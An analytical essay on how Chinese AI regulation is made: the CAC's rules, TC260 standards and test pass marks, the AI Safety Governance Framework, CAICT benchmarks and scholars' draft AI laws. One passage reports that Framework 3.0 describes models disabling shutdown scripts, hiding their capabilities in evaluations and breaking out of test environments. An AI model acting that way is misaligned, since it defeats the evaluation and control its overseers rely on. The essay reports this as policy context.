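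The other candidate is New York City. Its mayor had ordered city agencies to disclose the algorithms they used to make decisions, and the city published the results in a directory. One entry described a model for assessing teachers that compared their students' achievement with predictions. When the CAC consulted experts on the algorithm rule, one of them brought up this directory.

Liu's proposal is earlier and the New York example is linked to the drafting, but neither is strong evidence of where the registry came from. The drafters may never have read Liu's proposal, and Sheehan reports no contact between Liu and the CAC. The New York story indicates that the CAC heard the idea, but not what officials thought of it or whether they had already decided on a registry. The testimony here is only that somebody mentioned an example, whereas the advisers on delivery workers explained why a clause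 was added.

Mentions of foreign precedents are also common. Chinese scholars and regulators routinely study foreign policies, and Sheehan found that nearly all the early state media articles on deepfakes cited American research. With dozens of experts advising on a rule, somebody will probably mention a foreign precedent for almost any provision, including those officials would have written anyway.

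New York's directory resembles the public part of China's registry in describing what an algorithm is for, roughly how it works and sometimes what data its developers used to train it. But almost anyone making a public list of algorithms would include those things. Similarity is good evidence of borrowing only when the shared feature is so arbitrary that two people would be unlikely to choose it independently, as with the term "deep synthesis". The two lists also differ greatly in scope, since New York's covers the government's algorithms and China's covers those of companies.

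Better evidence points to the CAC itself as the source. Chinese agencies have long kept registries of construction projects, books, websites and much else, and the CAC created one for blockchains in 2019. The rule requires registration if a service has "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". This unusual wording also appears in the title of a CAC rule on security assessments from November 2018, which Angela Zhang cites in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. The CAC evidently based much of the registry on its own earlier measures.

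When the CAC published the first batch of filings in August 2022, it disclosed the kind of detail that earlier Chinese registries had not. Liu had argued for public disclosure and New York had practised it, so if either influenced the CAC, it was most likely on this point. The evidence doesn't show whether either one did.

### Did the leadership dictate the rules?

Sheehan concludes from these histories that "top-down edicts" from the Party leadership did not create China's AI rules. Xi and other leaders sometimes give general guidance, but in his account mid-level officials, scholars, journalists and companies have done most of the shaping.

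Xi does make detailed decisions on some subjects. Sheehan cites the crackdown on private tutoring, the cancelled stock market listing of the finance company Ant Group, and the zero-COVID policy. Three things suggest that AI was different. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other areas, but they did not do so for the AI rules. The rules also lack the uncompromising approach that Sheehan considers typical of Xi's interventions. Finally, many provisions trace back to scholars and think tanks.

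State media have every reason to give Xi credit, so their silence is decent evidence. The argument from Xi's style is weaker, since it rests on an impression. The argument from the provisions has a selection problem, because Sheehan looked most closely at provisions that seemed out of place in rules about online content, and these are the ones most likely to have come from outside the Party. Both rules were originally meant to control content, and Sheehan's own history of Toutiao traces that purpose to the Party.

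The main evidence on the other side is the Party Central Committee's December 2020 outline, which named both technologies (translated in DigiChina's *Implementation Outline for the Construction of a Rule of Law Society*, 2020). The CAC completed a rule on each within two years. When it explained the algorithm rule to reporters in January 2022, it cited the outline before any other document (Qilu Evening News, 2022).

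Still, the Central Committee wrote very little about either technology. It put them in a clause that also covers live-streaming, independent social media accounts and question-and-answer sites, and that doesn't mention registries, labels or delivery workers. The Central Committee didn't determine the pace of the work either. In the same sentence, it called for a revision of the measures on internet information services, and the CAC was still consulting on that revision in 2026. The CAC also replaced the Central Committee's term "deepfakes" in the rule it wrote in response.

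The CAC had also begun regulating both technologies before the outline appeared, with rules on deepfakes in November 2019 and rules that partly covered recommendation systems a month later. Sheehan therefore interprets the outline as a sign that the CAC had persuaded the Central Committee to endorse its projects. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is no better than the evidence that Tencent lobbied for "deep synthesis". In both cases the timing fits and the motive is obvious, but there is no public record of how the words got into the document.

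The algorithm rule's requirement that providers "uphold mainstream value orientations" can be traced more directly, to Xi's own words. Wan Xinrong, a scholar of Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University, quotes an instruction from Xi to harness algorithms with a "mainstream value orientation" (主流价值导向) and improve the guidance of public opinion. The remark almost certainly dates from January 2019, when Xi led a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, at the offices of *People's Daily*. *Xi urges greater use of new media* (Xu and Cao, 2019) reports that the session was about new media and guiding public opinion.

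This is strong evidence by the standard of the Tencent case. The phrase is distinctive, Xi applied it to algorithms nearly three years before the rule, and CAC officials could hardly have missed a speech by Xi about their own field. Some of the leadership's language clearly reached the text.

It is less clear that Xi's remark changed what companies had to do. *People's Daily* had demanded much the same thing in 2016. Officials also routinely repeat Xi's phrases. Xi said in 2018 that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable", and the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was still using the slogan in an essay in April 2025. A phrase from Xi in a rule is good evidence that the drafters deferred to him, but weaker evidence that he changed the obligations they wrote.

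### Leaders set the agenda, others write the text

These findings are consistent if leaders choose the subjects and other people write the rules. Sheehan describes Xi as setting the "direction of travel" and serving as the "ultimate backstop" for decisions. Zhang explains how this can work without detailed orders. Chinese officials' careers depend on their superiors, so agencies watch for signals from the top and adjust to them. But each agency also has its own mission, and agencies often disagree about what to do.

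The Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, its first on the subject since 2018 according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, fits this picture fairly well. Xi called for faster work on laws and regulations, and for systems of "technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". The newsletter described the remark about early warning as one of the most specific statements on AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document. But the official summary did not mention generative AI by name, so other people had to work out what an early-warning system would involve.

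The companion rule suggests that agencies kept a lot of discretion over such things. The duty to report serious safety risks to the authorities would have been one way to get early warnings, but the agencies dropped it from the final text a year after Xi's speech. Xi had not been talking about AI companions in particular, so this was hardly defiance. But if the leadership had given detailed instructions about reporting, the agencies would probably have kept the duty.

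This explanation is very hard to disprove, because a rule that matches the leaders' wishes can be credited to their agenda-setting and any other rule to whoever wrote the text. For example, the generative AI measures were softened between April and July 2023. Zhang interprets the final version as a compromise in which agencies that favoured AI development prevailed over those that wanted strict controls. But Zhang also describes a leadership that urgently needed to restore confidence in a weak economy, with youth unemployment above 20 percent. The concessions could have come from bargaining between agencies, a signal from the leadership, or both.

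Setting an agenda can also settle much of a rule's content. Once the Party had decided that recommendation algorithms were a problem of public opinion, the internet regulator was the natural agency to write the rule, and content controls were bound to be at its centre. If the Party had seen them mainly as a problem of competition, the market regulator might have led the work and produced a different rule. Where an agency got its own subject onto the agenda, as Sheehan believes the CAC did in 2020, the explanation errs the other way, crediting the leaders with a choice that somebody below them made.

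Chinese leaders often steer policy through written comments on internal papers, and these comments normally stay secret. Officials who correctly guess what Xi wants don't need even those comments, and they may never write down an idea they expect him to reject. The absence of visible orders is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it looks. An adviser's recollection that the drafters dropped a proposal because they expected the leadership to object would be better evidence of the leadership's influence than newspaper searches, but Sheehan reports no such testimony.

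Sheehan's claim is most convincing for the two rules from 2021 and 2022 that it originally covered. Sheehan himself says Xi can dictate policy when he takes a major interest in an issue, and the 2025 session is a sign that Xi's interest in AI has grown. Leaders who left the details of recommendation algorithms to the CAC may be less willing to delegate those of a national AI law.

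## Technical institutes and standards committees

China's AI rules usually don't specify how much companies must do to comply. The generative AI measures of 2023 require providers to take effective steps to improve their training data, and Article 17 requires some of them to carry out a security assessment, but the measures set no threshold for meeting either requirement. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, sets those thresholds in documents written by institutes and companies.

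### From a duty to a pass mark

TC260 released its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) three months after the measures. Its best-known threshold required providers to blacklist any source of training data if more than 5 percent of its content was illegal or inappropriate, as Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* explains. The draft also set out 31 risks in five categories and required providers to add more foreign-language material to their training data.

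TC260 finalised the text in early 2024 as a technical document, TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, treats it as the yardstick for the Article 17 assessment. Providers use it to assess themselves, according to the scope clause in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, an English copy. These are its main tests:

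| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by keyword or classifier | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

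A provider may use a source in which almost 5 percent of the content is illegal, but a dataset made up entirely of such sources would almost certainly fail the manual check, which allows only 160 bad items in 4,000, so in practice the provider has to filter. A chatbot that refuses every awkward question would meet the requirement in one of the last two rows and fail the other. The measures themselves contain nothing about refusing too much.

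The people who write a test therefore help write the rule. The CAC drafted the duty, but TC260's drafters decided how much bad data was tolerable. A limit of 1 percent would have ruled out far more of the internet without any change to the measures. The drafters' influence is limited, though, because the CAC runs the filing system and could demand more than the test requires or overlook a failure.

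TC260 began upgrading the document to a national standard with a draft in 2024. The market regulator (SAMR) and the Standardisation Administration issued the final version, *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), on 25 April 2025, and it took effect that November.

The content changed between versions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated them, noted that the early 2024 text added a clause on the security of the hardware supply chain. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) reports that a later version had much more detail than an earlier draft on keeping personal and copyrighted material out of training data, but doubts that regulators could enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies were competing so fiercely. The emphasis changed less. CSET described SAMR's 2024 draft as mainly an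 effort to stop models producing content the Party finds objectionable, and AI Safety in China found that the final standards still dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks.

The requirements now take up about five pages, while the assessment methods, the part that most resembles an exam, take up thirteen pages in Appendix B. That appendix is listed in the contents as "informative" (资料性), which in a Chinese standard means guidance rather than a requirement. The distinction probably matters little to a company preparing a filing, because its assessors need some method and this is the published one.

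A standard can be issued before the rule it accompanies. SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) specifies how to make both the labels that users see and the ones hidden in a file. It was issued on 28 February 2025, and the agencies issued the labelling measures in March. Both took effect on 1 September. The standard's drafters must have been working while the measures were still unfinished, so each document could have influenced the other.

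### Reading a standard's front matter

The cover of a Chinese standard lists its issuers, and the preface often lists the drafting organisations (起草单位) and, separately, the individuals who were the main drafters (主要起草人). The CAC's rules include no comparable lists of drafters.

TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026) is a useful example. It is a draft guide to the secure use of AI, which ranks below a national standard, and its preface lists 22 organisations and 51 people. The organisations fall into these groups:

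| Type | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State institutes and data centres | 12 | China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), CNCERT |
| Technology companies | 6 | Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group |
| State-owned banks | 2 | Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China |
| Laboratories | 2 | Zhongguancun Laboratory, Shanghai AI Innovation Center |
| Universities | 0 | |

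Several of the state bodies are data or information centres for fields such as education, health and emergency management, and probably represented organisations that will use AI rather than build it. Two others, CNCERT and the Data and Technology Support Centre, work under the CAC, so the regulator can contribute to technical documents that do not carry its name.

The list ends with the character 等, meaning "and others", so an organization's absence from it proves very little. CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, is not named but could be one of the others, as could a university.

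The order of the list is informative at the top but much less so further down. The first organisation is usually the lead drafter, which fits here because CESI is first and houses TC260's secretariat. The rest are grouped roughly by type, with sector bodies first, then banks, laboratories and security institutes, and private companies last. Huawei is twentieth because it is a company, and it may have written more than the banks in seventh and eighth place.

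The list of people doesn't give their employers, so a reader has to match names with other sources. The eighth drafter is Wang Zhiwei, and CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the state broadcaster's website, quotes a Wang Zhiwei who heads a division at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre. The ninth, Zhang Zhen, shares a name with a CNCERT official who now helps lead TC260's work on AI safety. Both names are common in China, but both employers are on the list of organisations, so these are probably the same people.

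People named in several documents are more likely to be the ones who write the text than somebody who appears once, in fortieth place. Seven of the 51 names also appear in T/CSAC 023-2025, an association standard on generative AI services for minors, including Zhang Zhen, who is fifth in its list of 44. Seven shared names are very unlikely to be a coincidence, and they suggest that a fairly small group of specialists moves from one drafting team to the next.

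The standard on minors also suggests that an organisation listed as a drafter may have contributed little. Its drafting organisations include a maker of children's smartwatches and several education companies, which are clearly relevant, and two law firms and a newspaper, which could have contributed something. They also include Beike, a platform for buying and renting homes, and Mogo, a company that works on self-driving vehicles. Either may have employed an expert on child protection, but it seems more likely that they joined for the prestige of being named as drafters.

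A listing is good evidence that an organisation formally took part, and the organisation probably saw the text before the public did. Crediting it with a particular clause requires the same close match as for a co-issuer, which will rarely be possible with 22 or more candidates.

### TC260's AI safety working group

TC260 announced a working group on AI safety, WG9, on 20 March 2026. Until then a group on emerging technologies had handled most of the subject alongside others such as quantum computing. AI Safety in China lists the leaders of the new group:

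- Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, is the chair.
- Zhang Zhen of CNCERT is a vice-chair.
- Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair.
- Sheng Xiaobao of the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security is a vice-chair.
- Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center is a vice-chair.

CNCERT answers to the CAC and CAICT to MIIT, so three of the four vice-chairs come from institutes under the agencies that signed the deep synthesis rule. Unlike co-issuers, who sign only a finished rule, these institutes have seats before anyone drafts a standard, so they have a better chance to shape it. Their influence is also harder to see, because no later signature shows when they joined.

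The choice of chair may say something about the group's direction. At its first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for looking into ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. Neither idea is prominent in the 2025 generative AI standard. But a chair has more say over which projects a group takes on than over the sentences in them, and the first official list of priorities was more down-to-earth. On 4 April TC260 named six areas for 2026:

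- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- anthropomorphic interactive services
- AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

The third item matches the rule on AI companions, which the CAC and its co-issuers published six days later. The draft had been public since December, so TC260 could plan ahead without inside knowledge. In July, Fan Kefeng of CESI, which houses TC260's secretariat, called for standards to support the rule. TC260 had already made them a priority, so Fan was describing existing plans at least as much as lobbying for new ones.

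TC260 went further on agents, publishing a 90-page report that identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. The newsletter AI Safety in China expects a basic security framework for agents to come first. Its publisher, Concordia AI, has joined WG9, so the newsletter is well placed to know but isn't a detached observer.

### Three versions of the Governance Framework

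The AI Safety Governance Framework is TC260's broadest document on AI. A new version has come out every September since 2024, during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week, but the body that organised the work has changed.

| Version | Released | Organiser | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 9 Sep 2024 | TC260 | First list of risks and countermeasures |
| 2.0 | 15 Sep 2025 | CNCERT | Five risk levels; dangers of open-source models |
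| 3.0 | 14 Sep 2026 | TC260, with two bodies linked to the CAC | Agents, robots and autonomous cyberattacks |

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in 2024 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the committee collected opinions from across the AI community so that industry would accept the result.

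The release notice for the second version, which Geopolitechs translated, was more specific. CNCERT had organised AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write that version under the CAC's guidance. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the acknowledgements include government-linked technical institutes, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. An acknowledgement is even weaker evidence of authorship than being listed as a drafting organisation, since people can earn one by commenting on a draft.

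The preface to the third version mentions only "relevant" institutions and companies. Xinhua's release notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two of them, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre. Reading the announcement of a Chinese document as well as the document itself can therefore help identify who wrote it.

The 2026 notice no longer names CNCERT, and the reason is unclear. CNCERT may have handed over the organising work, or it may be among the institutions that the notice leaves unnamed. It is still active in the field: it has a vice-chair in WG9, and in March 2026 it issued a warning about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. For most purposes the change matters little, because CNCERT and the two bodies that the notice names all belong to the CAC's system, so the CAC has kept control of the framework.

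Staff from both newly named bodies explained the framework to state media a few days after its release. Wang Zhiwei spoke about gaps in testing, such as in checks for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components. Li Yangchun, a deputy director of an institute at the academy, said "we" had built an evaluation system that combined companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. "We" could mean Li's colleagues, which would suggest that they wrote the passages on evaluation, but it could easily mean China, since Li talks elsewhere in the same report about what "our country" does.

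Sources disagree about how the first version categorized risks. Geopolitechs says it had three types: those inherent in the technology, those from its use, and indirect effects on society such as lost jobs. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says version 2.0 added the third type. Both may be partly right. Version 1.0 mentioned employment in a vague sentence that Sheehan and Singer quote, and version 2.0 seems to have given the subject its own category.

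Version 2.0 also had much more on extreme risks. It warned that terrorists could use AI to get knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping such data out of training. It suggested circuit breakers and a one-click way to stop systems that escape human control. Sheehan and Singer regard its discussion of open-source models as the first authoritative one from the Chinese government.

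TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds sections on agents and robots, and a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents. A box describes reported cases of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their capabilities during evaluations, or broke out of test environments and into real systems to improve their scores. The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The section on agents covers planning, memory and tool use, much like TC260's report from the spring. The framework probably drew on that report, since both came from TC260, but the overlap alone is weak evidence because almost anyone writing about agents would cover these topics.

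Wen calls the non-binding framework a benchmark that regulators may follow, but its influence on standards is easier to trace than its influence on rules. Version 2.0 graded risks by a system's use, intelligence and scale, and SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five levels, from low to extremely serious. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on classification and grading. The following April, TC260 put the subject first on its list of priorities. The people who devised the levels in 2025 could therefore influence which AI applications are treated most strictly, even if none of them ever works on a binding rule.

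### CAICT and the industry alliance

CAICT is unusual because it works for a ministry and also runs an industry body. Its president, Yu Xiaohui, is secretary-general of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), and CAICT provides the alliance's secretariat, according to ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025).

The CAC has used the alliance even though CAICT belongs to a different agency. In 2019 and 2020, it worked through an alliance committee that gathered information from companies about deepfakes. The committee's head came from CAICT and later led the alliance's safety committee, so officials have had largely the same contact for years when they want to know what companies can do or would accept. It is not known what the CAC took from the committee's work, so this is evidence of a channel, not of influence on any provision.

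Today the alliance mostly produces voluntary commitments. It published a set on AI safety in December 2024. In July 2025 Yu helped launch an expanded version that also covered international cooperation and frontier risks. Thirteen companies signed a further set on AI agents in February 2026. When OpenClaw spread that spring, the alliance collected good practices from cloud providers and ran security tests. The alliance gives its members an early view of what regulators may later require and shows regulators what companies already do.

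The overlap makes CAICT's publications hard to attribute. The copyright page of CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, lists CAICT as the sole owner. But its four authors come from CAICT, the alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, according to ChinAI, a newsletter of translations by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Having authors from two ministries makes the report more interesting as a guide to official thinking, but doesn't make it a ministry's position. The alliance affiliation is less informative, because CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat and that author may well work for CAICT.

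CAICT also tests models. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity. Ding noticed that the results published in early 2025 covered only hallucination, meaning made-up answers. In one set of results, all 15 models hallucinated more than 10 percent of the time. Version 2.0 of the benchmark, from February 2026, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, but the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new categories. CAICT decides which parts of the benchmark to use and which results to publish. It has normally left out the names of the models, so outsiders can't tell from its results which company did badly.

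### The ethics review measures

CAICT's different jobs overlap most clearly in the AI ethics review measures of 2026. The measures require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they start. The draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that qualification. Organisations may pay an outside service centre to do the review instead. Some high-risk projects need a further expert review, which a service centre may also carry out.

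The measures leave most practical questions open, such as how to assess a risk or who is qualified to review a project. CAICT and CESI have announced that they will develop standards on these subjects and on the service centres themselves. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT has also indicated it may open its own service centre. CAICT is the research institute of MIIT, which led the measures, so it very probably advised on the text as well.

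If all of this happens, CAICT will have advised on the duty, written the standards for meeting it and charged organisations for reviews under those standards. There are innocent reasons for this. Few Chinese institutions know as much about testing AI as CAICT, and people who have carried out reviews may write better standards for them. But an institute that sells reviews has an interest in standards that make outside reviews attractive, or that suit its own methods better than a competitor's.

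Under Article 11 of the final measures, a service centre that carries out the first review of a project may not also do the expert review. This conflict-of-interest rule prevents a centre from checking its own work, but it wouldn't stop CAICT from writing the standard that its own centre and all the others have to meet.

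## Legal scholars and the proposed national AI law

A national AI law would move some of the biggest decisions about AI from the ministries up to the State Council and the NPC. The state has not published a draft, but at least four groups of Chinese legal scholars have written their own. These drafts come with named authors, version numbers and press launches, so it is much easier to tell who wrote them than who wrote any of the CAC's rules. It is harder to tell whether they have affected the official work.

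### Why scholars write whole laws

Part of the reason is procedural. Under the Legislation Law, whoever submits a bill to the legislature must include the full text of the proposed law and an explanation. Officials can copy sentences from a scholar's complete draft, whereas they would have to turn a principle argued in a journal into legal provisions themselves or find someone else to do it. Writing a complete draft also forces scholars to settle details they could skip in an essay, such as which agency is in charge and how large the fines are.

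The groups are also competing. Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024), in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a symposium in a Beihang University journal, debated whether China needs an AI law. The journal's editors wrote that most academics wanted to speed up AI legislation but disagreed about its goals, structure and rules. Scholars with strong views on those questions have good reason to publish a draft before officials settle on theirs. Prestige probably matters too, since Zhejiang University put its name in the title of its draft.

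A finished draft can reach officials and legislators by several routes:

- An official body commissions the draft, or brings the scholars into its own drafting team. The Legislation Law permits both for specialised subjects.
- Legislative staff invite scholars to seminars, expert meetings or hearings on a bill.
- Scholars hold advisory posts, as the CAC's legal advisers do.
- Scholars send internal reports to leaders through their institutions.
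- Deputies to the NPC take up the idea. A delegation or a group of 30 deputies can submit a bill, and any deputy can make a suggestion.

Scholars can't yet influence the AI law through hearings because there is no bill. Internal reports could be their most effective way to influence it, but outsiders would hardly know because these reports normally stay secret.

Deputies' proposals are public, but they usually contain little about a particular draft. Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) reports that Li Shiliang, a deputy who heads the Sichuan Lawyers Association, called for steady progress on AI legislation at the NPC's 2026 session. Any of the four groups could welcome that call, since it supports legislation in general.

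The Zhejiang team took a more direct approach, meeting a task force from the NDRC, the economic planner, on 10 July 2026 to exchange ideas about the law, according to Yang Feng's *AI造成损害找不到责任方？* (2026), a report for the news outlet Cover News. It also worked on its draft alongside research for two local Hangzhou regulations, one of them on the AI industry, according to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). Local regulations let scholars try out provisions years before a national law could pass.

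### Four expert drafts

In the table, CASS is the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and CUPL is the China University of Political Science and Law.

| Draft | Lead author | Length | Regulatory model | Advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CASS, Aug 2023, now at version 4.0 | Zhou Hui | About 30 pages | Permits for whatever is on a "negative list" | Outside reviews of foundation models; human control |
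| CUPL, Mar 2024 | Zhang Linghan | About 30 pages | Comprehensive law with extra duties for "critical AI" | Large foundation models count as critical |
| Nanjing University, 9 Apr 2026 | Chen Kun | 13 pages | Short basic law; later rules supply the detail | Some capabilities count as high-risk |
| Zhejiang University, 24 Sep 2026, version 2.0 on 7 Nov | Li Wenlong | 99 articles (version 1.0) | Duties depend on the task | No thresholds by size or computing power alone; rules for agents |

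Of the four groups, CASS has the closest formal tie to the government, because it is a research institution under the State Council. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) of the first version credits a research group within a CASS "Major National Condition Research Project" on AI ethics review. Zhou Hui, who led it, is deputy director of the academy's office for cyber and information law. But funding a research project is not the same as commissioning a draft law, and CASS scholars do not all agree with Zhou. Zhi Zhenfeng, of the academy's Institute of Law, prefers regulating one field at a time for now.

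Zhang Linghan led seven institutions in writing the CUPL draft and has also served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. The Zhejiang draft came from four bodies at or linked to the university. Li Wenlong, a researcher at its law school, drafted the text, and Sun Xiaoxia, who heads its institute for digital rule of law, presented the theory behind it.

The drafts differ most in how they decide which AI to regulate strictly. Under the CASS model, anyone who wants to develop or provide AI on the negative list first needs a government permit. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) that the first version did not specify how officials would draw up the list. That would let whichever agency draws up the list decide which AI needs a permit.

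Chen Kun's Nanjing draft deliberately leaves out even more. Chen had argued for four parallel laws: a basic law and separate laws on risk, innovation and public-sector use of AI. The draft is the basic law. It bans some uses, such as manipulating minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and lists high-risk activities, but leaves most of the detail to ministries. AI Safety in China describes it as much less comprehensive than the EU's AI Act.

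The Zhejiang draft starts from Sun's theory that danger comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliable its judgement is and what task people give it. It grades each of these separately:

- Capability has four levels, from assisting a person to acting autonomously.
- "Cognitive maturity", which covers accuracy, error correction and human control among other things, also has four levels.
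- The task's impact has three levels. Tasks that affect health, liberty, education or jobs count as high-impact by default.

An AI that reads medical scans well could therefore handle routine cases but not rare diseases. Sun told Red Star News that the team still had to work out how to test cognitive maturity and how big a gap counts as a mismatch. If this became law, the standards committees would probably have to answer both questions, which would give them much of the power over who may use AI for what.

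### What the drafts do about advanced AI

The CUPL draft treats foundation models (large models with many uses) as critical AI once they pass a certain level of computing power, parameters or use. The Zhejiang draft bars using size, computing power or a single overall score alone to decide whether a system is high-impact, whether it may enter the market or who is liable.

A model's size is easy to measure but a poor guide to harm, since a small model that rejects job applicants can hurt many people. However, a regulator who waits until a model is used for a high-impact task may get involved late, after a company has trained and released a dangerous general-purpose model. The Zhejiang capability grading partly solves this problem because it considers autonomy and access to tools.

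The CASS draft deals with foundation models more directly. In the first version, Article 43 requires an independent body, made up mostly of outsiders, to write an annual social responsibility report on them, and Articles 25 and 50 require human control of AI. Version 3.0, from March 2025, added protection for whistleblowers, including those who report that a company distorted safety assessment results. According to AI Safety in China, that version otherwise changed little on safety.

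Zhejiang's version 2.0 has the most detailed provisions on AI agents. Users must be able to set an agent's purpose, permissions and time limit, and the agent may not widen its own permissions by reinterpreting the task or calling other tools. In Li's example in Yang (2026), *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, an agent asked only to compare prices at two restaurants may not place an order. An agent may transfer money, delete important data or control devices only with human confirmation or within limits the user has set beforehand.

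Companies influenced the Zhejiang draft. The drafting team visited more than 20 AI companies in Hangzhou and large internet companies elsewhere to ask what was hindering their growth and their expansion abroad. Over the same months, the team cut the text from 174 articles to 99. Scholars told Caixin, in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026), that the draft responded to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch.

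Alibaba may have influenced the text. At the September launch, Gu Wei, a compliance director at the company, argued that the law should not automatically treat an agent's actions as the user's own. The team said it would consider comments from the meeting, and six weeks later version 2.0 included provisions along those lines. The timing is consistent with Alibaba's influence, but anyone writing rules for agents would have had to address the same question. If officials later copied those provisions, Alibaba could have influenced a national law without submitting a comment to the state.

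### Where the official work stands

The State Council announced in its 2023 legislative plan that it would work towards a draft AI law. More than three years later, officials are still promising to speed up:

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they said about AI legislation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | He Rong, justice minister | Faster research on legislation for AI and other fields this year |
| 11 May | State Council's annual plan | Faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for AI's healthy development |
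| 11 May | NPC Standing Committee's annual plan | "Relevant parties" to research and draft; review if circumstances allow |
| 31 July | Jiang Yi, NDRC spokesperson | Faster progress on an "AI law" |
| 3 November | Wang Ruomeng, NDRC official | Faster work on "basic, comprehensive" legislation |

Of these, the Standing Committee's plan, which Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026) quotes, matters most for timing. It lists AI among the preparatory projects, which have no fixed date for review. By 30 September the Standing Committee had received no bill, and the state had published no timetable.

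Wang's November statement was less of a step forward than it appeared. According to Caixin, Wang also promised legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, a list that follows the State Council's May plan almost word for word. Wang's word "basic" (基础性) is not in the May passage. It might mean a general law with more specific ones under it, which would resemble Chen's plan for four laws. But "basic" is common in Chinese policy documents, and Wang also called the law "comprehensive", which the Nanjing draft deliberately is not.

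### Who holds the pen

The state has not said publicly which body is drafting the law. The "relevant parties" in the Standing Committee's plan could be almost anyone.

The NDRC is the most likely candidate. Its officials made both of the most recent promises, and its task force discussed the legislation with the Zhejiang team. The task force is called a 专班, a word regulators sometimes use for a drafting group. The CAC, which led most of the binding rules, does not appear in the table above.

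This evidence is only suggestive. Jiang and Wang both spoke at NDRC press conferences, where the speakers are naturally NDRC officials. Other ministries could have their own task forces, and Red Star News mentions exchanges with "relevant ministries" without naming them. The Ministry of Justice reviews bills for the State Council and sometimes drafts them, so He Rong's statement is consistent with either role.

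If the NDRC is leading the drafting, the law will probably focus more on economic growth than the CAC's rules have. In *超30%增速 人工智能成为经济增长的澎湃动力源*, a report for the state broadcaster, Zhang and Liu (2026) list the AI law among Jiang's measures for high-quality development of the industry. Jiang also listed systems for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, but this reveals little about the NDRC's own views on safety because Xi had used nearly the same words at the Politburo's session in April 2025.

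### The case against a law now

Some Chinese experts think a comprehensive law would be a mistake at this stage. In April 2026, the month of the Nanjing draft, two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that a systematic one was "not advisable", because it would be too rigid to keep up with the technology.

Zhi Zhenfeng gave Legal Daily a fuller version of the argument in July. Zhi thinks small, fast rules on particular problems have worked well. AI in hospitals has little in common with AI in banks, so a law covering both would end up relying on vague principles. Court cases, local regulations and pilot projects can meanwhile provide experience for a national law. Zhi would delay that law until legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules are working.

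Supporters have partial answers to these points. A short law like Nanjing's is less likely to become outdated, and the Zhejiang draft would have companies reassess a system whenever it or its task changes. But the Nanjing draft's brevity also makes it vaguer, which strengthens Zhi's complaint about empty principles. A more detailed law would weaken that complaint but be more open to the objection about rigidity.

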